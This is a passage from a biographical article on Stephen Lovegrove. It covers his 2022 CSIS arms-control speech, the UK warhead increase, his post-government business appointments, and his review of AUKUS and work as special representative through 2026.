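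Parliamentary committees criticised the government, rather than Lovegrove, over Ukraine. The Guardian (2022) reported that the Commons Defence Committee had called ministers "arrogant and unwilling to learn the lessons" of defence errors, including in Ukraine. The Foreign Affairs Committee worried that the confusion of the Kabul airlift might recur. It cited reports that staff from the two departments merged into the Foreign Office in 2020 still had incompatible computer systems, which had slowed the response to Afghanistan and were slowing the response to Ukraine. The Foreign Office promised a single system during 2022.

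### The CSIS speech

On 27 July 2022, five months into the war in Ukraine, Lovegrove set out his thinking at CSIS, starting from strategic stability, a balance between armed powers that minimises the risk of nuclear conflict. American strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. Each side wanted speed and surprise to protect itself, but if either could gain by striking first, both had a reason to fire early in a crisis. The remedy was to remove that gain through deterrence and arms control.

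Lovegrove thought this balance was failing for several reasons. Cold War planners pictured escalation as a ladder, with steps they could monitor and respond to. Cyberattacks, weapons in space and covert action have since added many more routes to war. He borrowed the term "escalation wormholes" from the analysts Rebecca Hersman and Heather Williams, who use it to warn of sudden failures of deterrence that lead straight to a major conflict. The two Cold War blocs had also come to understand each other's military doctrine, whereas Russian and Chinese doctrine is now opaque.

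Lovegrove blamed Russian violations for the collapse of several treaties, including the one on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights. But the United States formally withdrew from both, and several of its European allies regretted its decision to leave Open Skies.

The agreements that survive were mostly designed for two blocs, he argued, and often assume a clear line between civilian and military technology. He proposed "integrated arms control", which would cover several domains and technologies at once and involve more states and companies. It would have to deal with four overlapping kinds of proliferation:

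- Cheap weapons are spreading to more users. These include simple drones, small arms, cyber weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.
- The most powerful states are developing systems that could upset the strategic balance, such as hypersonic glide vehicles and weapons in space.
- Rogue states may build traditional nuclear weapons and prompt their neighbours to do the same.
- Existing nuclear powers are adding new kinds of nuclear weapon and using them to threaten others.

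Weapons can move from the second group to the first. Lovegrove cited an estimate that three countries had dedicated land-attack cruise missiles in 2001, and that at least 23 countries and one non-state group had them by 2022.

### Four principles and what followed

His first principle was to regulate behaviour, since major powers were unlikely to agree soon on limits for particular weapons. He praised an American pledge not to test missiles that destroy satellites. That December, the UN General Assembly backed a halt to such tests by 155 votes to 9. Russia, which had blown up one of its own satellites a year earlier, voted against, as did China, so the halt had wide support but not from the states it most needed to restrain.

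The second was to widen the conversation to more countries, and to companies and technical experts. Lovegrove did not discuss the drawback that every new participant may also be able to block a decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, has 191 parties, and its review conferences work by consensus. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops had occupied. Lovegrove had warned that most such conferences do not produce a document that everyone puts into practice.

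Third, he wanted dialogue to start before there was a treaty to negotiate. He said Cold War talks had been valuable because they taught each side how the other thought. He supported President Biden's proposal for talks with China. The United States and China held a round in November 2023, but China suspended the talks the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

The fourth principle was to renew confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about forces and plans so that neither side misreads the other. Lovegrove acknowledged that the invasion of Ukraine was the clearest example of these measures collapsing, but believed progress was possible "irrespective of wider political contexts". He mentioned AI once in the speech, as a possible tool for verification and enforcement.

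The fate of New START counts against that belief. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Lovegrove had given British support for its extension as an example of keeping useful agreements going. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Lovegrove was right that the major powers would not soon sign new treaties, but the politics he hoped to work around also stopped the talks and exchanges he wanted in the meantime. He offered Russia and China little reason to take part beyond their own self-interest.

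The Guardian called the speech "a welcome piece of strategic thinking", but thought his own ministers most needed to hear it.

### The British warhead increase

Seth Jones, who chaired the event, asked how Britain's own plans fitted this agenda. The Integrated Review had raised the ceiling on the nuclear stockpile to 260 warheads, reversing a plan to cut it from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. Lovegrove answered that Britain keeps the minimum it needs for a credible deterrent, and that long study had shown this required "a very small increase". Britain had only one way of delivering its weapons and the smallest stockpile of the "avowed" nuclear nations. It remained committed to Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires negotiations in good faith towards disarmament. (AUKUS was not a proliferation issue either, in his view, because the submarines would carry no nuclear weapons.)

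Lovegrove's phrase "very small" is hard to defend, because the new ceiling is 16 per cent above the old one and 44 per cent above the planned one. Britain has the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear states that the treaty recognises, but India and Pakistan, which are open about their weapons, have fewer warheads. He also said that Britain's total was "way below" everybody else's, though France has only about 290 warheads.

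The legal objection is that Article 6 points towards fewer weapons. A spokesman for the UN Secretary-General said in March 2021 that the increase was contrary to Britain's obligations, and two international lawyers, Christine Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu, reached the same view in an opinion for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The government answers that the article requires negotiation but does not limit stockpiles in the meantime. That reading is tenable, but it makes it harder to ask other countries for restraint.

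Under the review, Britain also stopped publishing figures for its operational warheads and deployed missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Lovegrove's fourth principle, since he had told the same audience that trust grows when states are open about their military capabilities.

### Replacement

Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September 2022 and the next day named Sir Tim Barrow to replace Lovegrove. Barrow was a senior Foreign Office official and former ambassador to Ukraine, Russia and the European Union. Counter Terror Business' *Sir Tim Barrow appointed National Security Adviser* reports that Truss cited his experience, including his work on the response to the war in Ukraine. Barrow took over on 14 September. After 18 months as adviser, Lovegrove moved to a short-term post as Truss's defence industrial adviser, as Markson (2022) reported in *FCDO second perm sec named national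 security adviser*.

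## Defence industry, India and AUKUS since 2022

Lovegrove was defence industrial adviser for about three months, under Truss and then Rishi Sunak, and little is known about what he did. The main official evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which until 2025 advised on jobs taken by former ministers and senior officials. ACOBA's *Lovegrove, Stephen* dates his departure to December 2022, but none of the committee's three letters about his later jobs describes his duties as adviser. In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (September 2023), on his move to Lazard, the Cabinet Office argued that his inside knowledge had become less useful since October 2022, after he left his "most recent substantive role". That seems to mean the post of National Security Adviser, so officials apparently did not think the industrial job had given him much sensitive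 information.

Almost as little is known about his work on India. In July 2022, while still National Security Adviser, he discussed defence and technology in Delhi with Ajit Doval, his Indian counterpart, and S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister. Britain and India launched a joint defence industry group that October, during his months as industrial adviser, and agreed a defence industrial roadmap in 2025. Given the timing, he may have worked on the group, but no known document links him to either.

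### Jobs after government

ACOBA attached the same basic conditions to each of his new jobs. He could not use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving Crown service, he could not lobby the British government for an employer or advise on bids for government work.

Lovegrove became a paid, part-time fellow at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, teaching graduate students and joining seminars on energy security and geopolitics. In its *Business Appointment Application* (July 2023), ACOBA saw little risk because he had made no decisions about the university and was joining it as an academic.

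The Lazard appointment was harder to assess because ACOBA could not know who the bank's clients would be. Lovegrove joined the bank in September 2023 as a senior adviser on corporate finance and geopolitics. For two years, ACOBA barred him from advising on any matter he had been specifically involved in during his last three government posts. The Cabinet Office also disclosed that he had attended two business dinners with Lazard, in July 2013 and February 2014. He was then running the energy department, which Lazard was advising on Hinkley Point C under a £2.6 million contract. The department had awarded that contract the year before he arrived, and ACOBA found no evidence that he had made any decision with a job at Lazard in mind.

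He has also held a post at Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds health research. ACOBA's list of its advice to him, last updated in December 2023, does not include Wellcome. He would not have needed advice for a job he took after the two-year period for seeking it had ended.

His move to Rolls-Royce SMR as chair in December 2023 raised the most difficult questions. The company's reactors are for civil electricity, but its majority shareholder, Rolls-Royce plc, has defence contracts worth billions of pounds and is the only British supplier of reactors for nuclear submarines. Rolls-Royce's chief executive approached Lovegrove about the job, knowing of his work on Hinkley Point C.

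Lovegrove told ACOBA that the main Rolls-Royce contracts predated his time at the Ministry of Defence by decades and that he had no part in negotiating them. The ministry confirmed this but added that it had agreed several new contracts with Rolls-Royce while he was there. He was responsible for those as accounting officer, though not for their detail. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2023) limited him for two years to chairing the board and barred him from advising on defence.

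Critics of the "revolving door" between government and business worry that officials will favour a future employer while in office, or give it an unfair advantage afterwards. There is no evidence that Lovegrove favoured a future employer, but an unfair advantage is harder to rule out. Rolls-Royce SMR was competing for a government contract to build small reactors, and he agreed not to work on the bid or talk to officials about it. But the board he chaired had to approve the bid before the company submitted it, and ACOBA allowed him to advise the board on its strategy and proposals. The distinction between giving that advice and working on the bid is fine, and the committee left it largely to him to observe it.

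### The 2021 agreement and the proliferation dispute

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Australia cancelled a large order for French submarines to join the pact, and France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra in protest. Under Pillar 1, Australia will replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons, according to the Australian Embassy, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). It will first buy three used Virginia-class submarines from the US Navy early in the next decade, then build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, with Britain. Pillar 2 covers other advanced military technology.

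Lovegrove was National Security Adviser when the leaders announced AUKUS, but there is little public evidence that he personally influenced the deal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government Appoints Sir Stephen Lovegrove As AUKUS Adviser* (2024) notes his post at the time but does not credit him with negotiating the deal. He told the Defence Committee in November 2025 that Johnson had decided to push it through, partly because a second submarine industry in Australia would make Britain's more resilient. Lovegrove's own known contribution was to brief Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and, as he told ACOBA, Rolls-Royce, which was bound to supply the reactors.

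In his 2022 speech at CSIS, Lovegrove said AUKUS was not a proliferation issue because the submarines would carry no nuclear weapons. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, however, called the pact a serious proliferation risk that would fuel an arms race, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *不止中国，AUKUS还想针对俄罗斯？* (2026).

China opposes AUKUS for its own reasons, but independent critics worry about the reactor fuel. British and American submarines run on uranium enriched enough for use in bombs, and Australia is set to be the first country without nuclear weapons to operate such submarines. Under the inspection rules that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while the material powers a submarine. Another government could cite Australia's example and use the same exemption to hide material for a bomb.

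The AUKUS partners reply that Australia will receive sealed reactors and will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. In June 2026 Australia was still discussing inspection terms with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The dispute returned to the agency's board that September, and Britain responded for all three partners in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). Lovegrove was right that no nuclear weapons would be transferred, and the treaty does not ban nuclear propulsion. But his answer did not address the precedent, and the danger it poses will depend on how strict Australia's inspection terms are.

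### The 2024 review

Labour won the election of July 2024, and in August the new government asked Lovegrove to review Britain's progress on AUKUS. According to Bourke's *AUKUS under review*, the Conservatives had not been considering a review. Lovegrove started in September and delivered his report just before Christmas, though the Ministry of Defence had wanted it by the end of October. In a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2024), ministers told Parliament that the report's conclusions would feed into their wider defence review.

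Lovegrove said he had complete freedom to look at whatever he wanted. But ministers already supported AUKUS and only wanted to know whether it was on track, so his review did not test the case against the pact. Paul Keating, a former Australian prime minister, has made that case bluntly, arguing that the submarines serve American interests, do not meet any Australian defence need and make war with China more likely.

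The review had four parts:

- On submarines, Lovegrove found good progress but thought Britain had to speed up to meet its dates.
- Pillar 2 had too many ideas and too little money and staff behind each.
- Central leadership had weakened in all three countries, following changes of government and the departure of key officials.
- Governments needed to explain AUKUS better, both to their own publics and to other countries.

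The report is classified. Lovegrove told the Defence Committee that he would be "very happy" to see a version published, and he had already sent a redacted version to Washington and Canberra. He has also described the findings in public, for example in the Perth USAsia Centre's *What were the key takeaways from the UK's AUKUS review?* (2025). But in May 2026 Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office, said the government would not publish the report, to protect the confidentiality of the people Lovegrove had consulted. Jarvis added that ministers had accepted the recommendations and that the resulting work was complete or well under way, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS: Disclosure of Information* (2026), but outsiders cannot check this against the report.

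In April 2025 Starmer made Lovegrove his Special Representative on AUKUS, initially for a year. The UK Government announced that he would go to Washington that week to present his findings, then to Canberra after the Australian election.

### Rolls-Royce SMR and the AUKUS role

Lovegrove was already chairing Rolls-Royce SMR when he began the review, and he still was in mid-2026. ACOBA's conditions were meant to stop him using government knowledge to help the company, but they did not cover the possibility that his advice to the government could benefit the company's owner. By ACOBA's dates, the two-year restrictions ran out in December 2024, the month he delivered his report.

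The conflict of interest is indirect. Rolls-Royce SMR does not make submarine reactors, and Lovegrove could hardly steer that work towards Rolls-Royce plc, which is already Britain's only supplier. But he recommended building submarines faster, and he has described the large investments going into Rolls-Royce's site in Derby. In June 2025, two months after he became special representative, the government chose Rolls-Royce SMR as its preferred bidder for small reactors. There is no evidence that he influenced that choice.

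He mentioned to the Defence Committee that he was "involved in civil nuclear as well", but no member asked how he kept the roles apart. ACOBA's 2023 letter covers only how he was to separate civil nuclear work from defence at the company. How the government handles the overlap with AUKUS is unclear.

### A small office and an American review

The special representative has no executive authority. Lovegrove told the Defence Committee that he had a team of about three in the Cabinet Office, none working entirely full time on AUKUS, and could draw on the Ministry of Defence's nuclear staff. He had spoken to Starmer about AUKUS "a couple of" times in his first seven months, with no fixed schedule, though he saw the defence and foreign secretaries regularly.

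Lovegrove said he had not yet had trouble getting things done, because he knew the system and many of the people in it. Tan Dhesi, the committee's chair, confirmed that everyone its members had met in the United States and Australia had also met him. But these advantages are largely personal, so a successor without his contacts might find the job much harder.

The main uncertainty that year came from Washington, where the Pentagon began its own review in June 2025. It was led by Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official whom Monash Lens' *AUKUS under scrutiny* (2025) described as "AUKUS-agnostic". American shipyards were building Virginia-class submarines too slowly, which raised doubts about whether the US Navy could spare any for Australia from 2032. *Lawmakers exhort Trump* (Zhang, 2025) reported that members of Congress urged President Trump to keep the pact.

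Lovegrove told MPs in November he had seen no sign that the Pentagon's review was putting the submarines in doubt. The Pentagon finished the review in December and the United States stayed in AUKUS, but the wait had delayed decisions on Pillar 2.

### Building the submarines

Lovegrove gave the committee rough dates of 2039 for the first British SSN-AUKUS and the very early 2040s for the first Australian one. The difficulty is Barrow-in-Furness, the only British shipyard that builds nuclear submarines. It is also building the Dreadnought submarines, so it has to run in effect two production lines on a cramped site. When he reviewed the programme, he judged that the yard was "not quite" making progress fast enough. By November 2025 he thought investment was picking up markedly, but said it would have to continue for at least 20 years.

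The government's 2025 defence review had set an ambition of "up to 12" of the new submarines. Michelle Scrogham, Barrow's MP, asked whether "up to" gave industry enough certainty. Lovegrove replied that ministers would settle the exact number years later, and that the figure mattered because it committed them to expanding Barrow now. The government had announced a target of one submarine every 18 months alongside this ambition. If the first arrived in 2039, the twelfth would follow in about 2055, so successive governments would have to keep funding the programme.

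Stopping and restarting submarine production would be expensive. Lovegrove described a bath-shaped cost curve, in which the first submarine of a class costs the most, later ones get cheaper, and the last cost more again as suppliers wind down. He also welcomed a rule change that lets the nuclear programme move money between financial years. When he ran the Ministry of Defence, he had wanted more financial margin for the programme for the same reason.

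Lovegrove supported an "AUKUS visa" for skilled workers but admitted that he had not concentrated on it and did not know how far it had progressed. Scrogham doubted that £220 million over ten years was enough to improve Barrow, where the main road in is mostly single-track. Lovegrove called the money "a start".

### Narrowing Pillar 2

The original Pillar 2 list included hypersonic weapons, AI, quantum technology and cyber. Lovegrove told the Defence Committee that these had been "relatively immature ideas" in 2021. He had recommended choosing far fewer areas, and by November 2025 British and Australian officials had agreed on about four. He could not name them because he thought they were classified. The proposals were waiting for the American review to end.

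Lovegrove thought a good AUKUS project should be advanced, useful to all three countries, and something to which each could contribute expertise and serious money. Ideally, the armed forces would also be able to use it soon. Many worthwhile technologies do not meet these criteria, and he thought countries should pursue them outside AUKUS.

He cited progress on sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines, including some work on AI and data sharing between them. He said little else about AI, except that the public should better understand how AI and cyber weapons are likely to complicate decisions in battle. He also cited looser American rules on exporting military technology, which make it easier for companies in the three countries to work together.

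Jesse Norman, a committee member, asked about admitting more partners. Lovegrove was "agnostic". He thought Japan, France or South Korea might have something special to offer, but he knew how hard it was to develop equipment even with one other country. He was more cautious here than in his arms control speech, where he had wanted more states and companies involved. The difference is reasonable, since a weapons project needs quick decisions and every extra partner brings more compromises.

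Lovegrove said he shared some of industry's frustration with the delay. By 2026 there was still no settled public list of priorities. Shephard's *Five years on* identified shared payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as the likely ones.

### The committee's verdict and the change of prime minister

The Defence Committee's report, published on 28 April 2026, still supported the reasons for AUKUS but warned of a drift into "bureaucratic obscurity" without stronger leadership from the Prime Minister, as UK Defence Journal reported in *Serious risks identified in new British submarine project*. The committee found that investment at Barrow had already slipped and that Pillar 2 was "rapidly losing credibility", according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *8th Report* (2026). It wanted ministers to publish Lovegrove's review, make his post permanent with enough staff, and pause any expansion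 of Pillar 2. It also wanted the United States and Australia to appoint their own envoys.

These conclusions partly support Lovegrove, who had made many of the same points in his review. They also suggest that a part-time role with occasional access to the Prime Minister had not been enough to fix the problems he identified. An adviser cannot release money for a shipyard or make three leaders meet, so the committee reasonably directed its main criticism at Starmer.

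On 2 June 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that Lovegrove's appointment would run for another year and that ministers would keep its length under review, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The extension runs to April 2027.

Later in June, Starmer agreed to resign after his defence secretary, John Healey, quit over defence spending. Lovegrove said Australia need not worry, because the investments in Barrow and Derby were so large that they were "sort of unturnoffables". Bourke reported in *UK AUKUS envoy Stephen Lovegrove tells Australia 'don't worry about us'* that Lovegrove wanted to continue under Andy Burnham, Starmer's expected successor, but said the decision was not his.

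Burnham was Prime Minister by the end of September, according to Newsroom America's coverage of a British embassy event. Lovegrove appeared at CSIS on 17 September, and Guancha, citing the Russian news agency TASS, described him as the Prime Minister's special representative. He probably still holds the post, though this is based on press reports rather than any known statement from Burnham.

At that event he said that most of Britain's AUKUS submarines would operate in the North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the far north, and that it was artificial to treat those waters and the Indo-Pacific as separate. Guancha presented this as a proposal to aim AUKUS at Russia too. Lovegrove had similarly told MPs ten months earlier that the pact's greatest value to Britain was deterrence closer to home.
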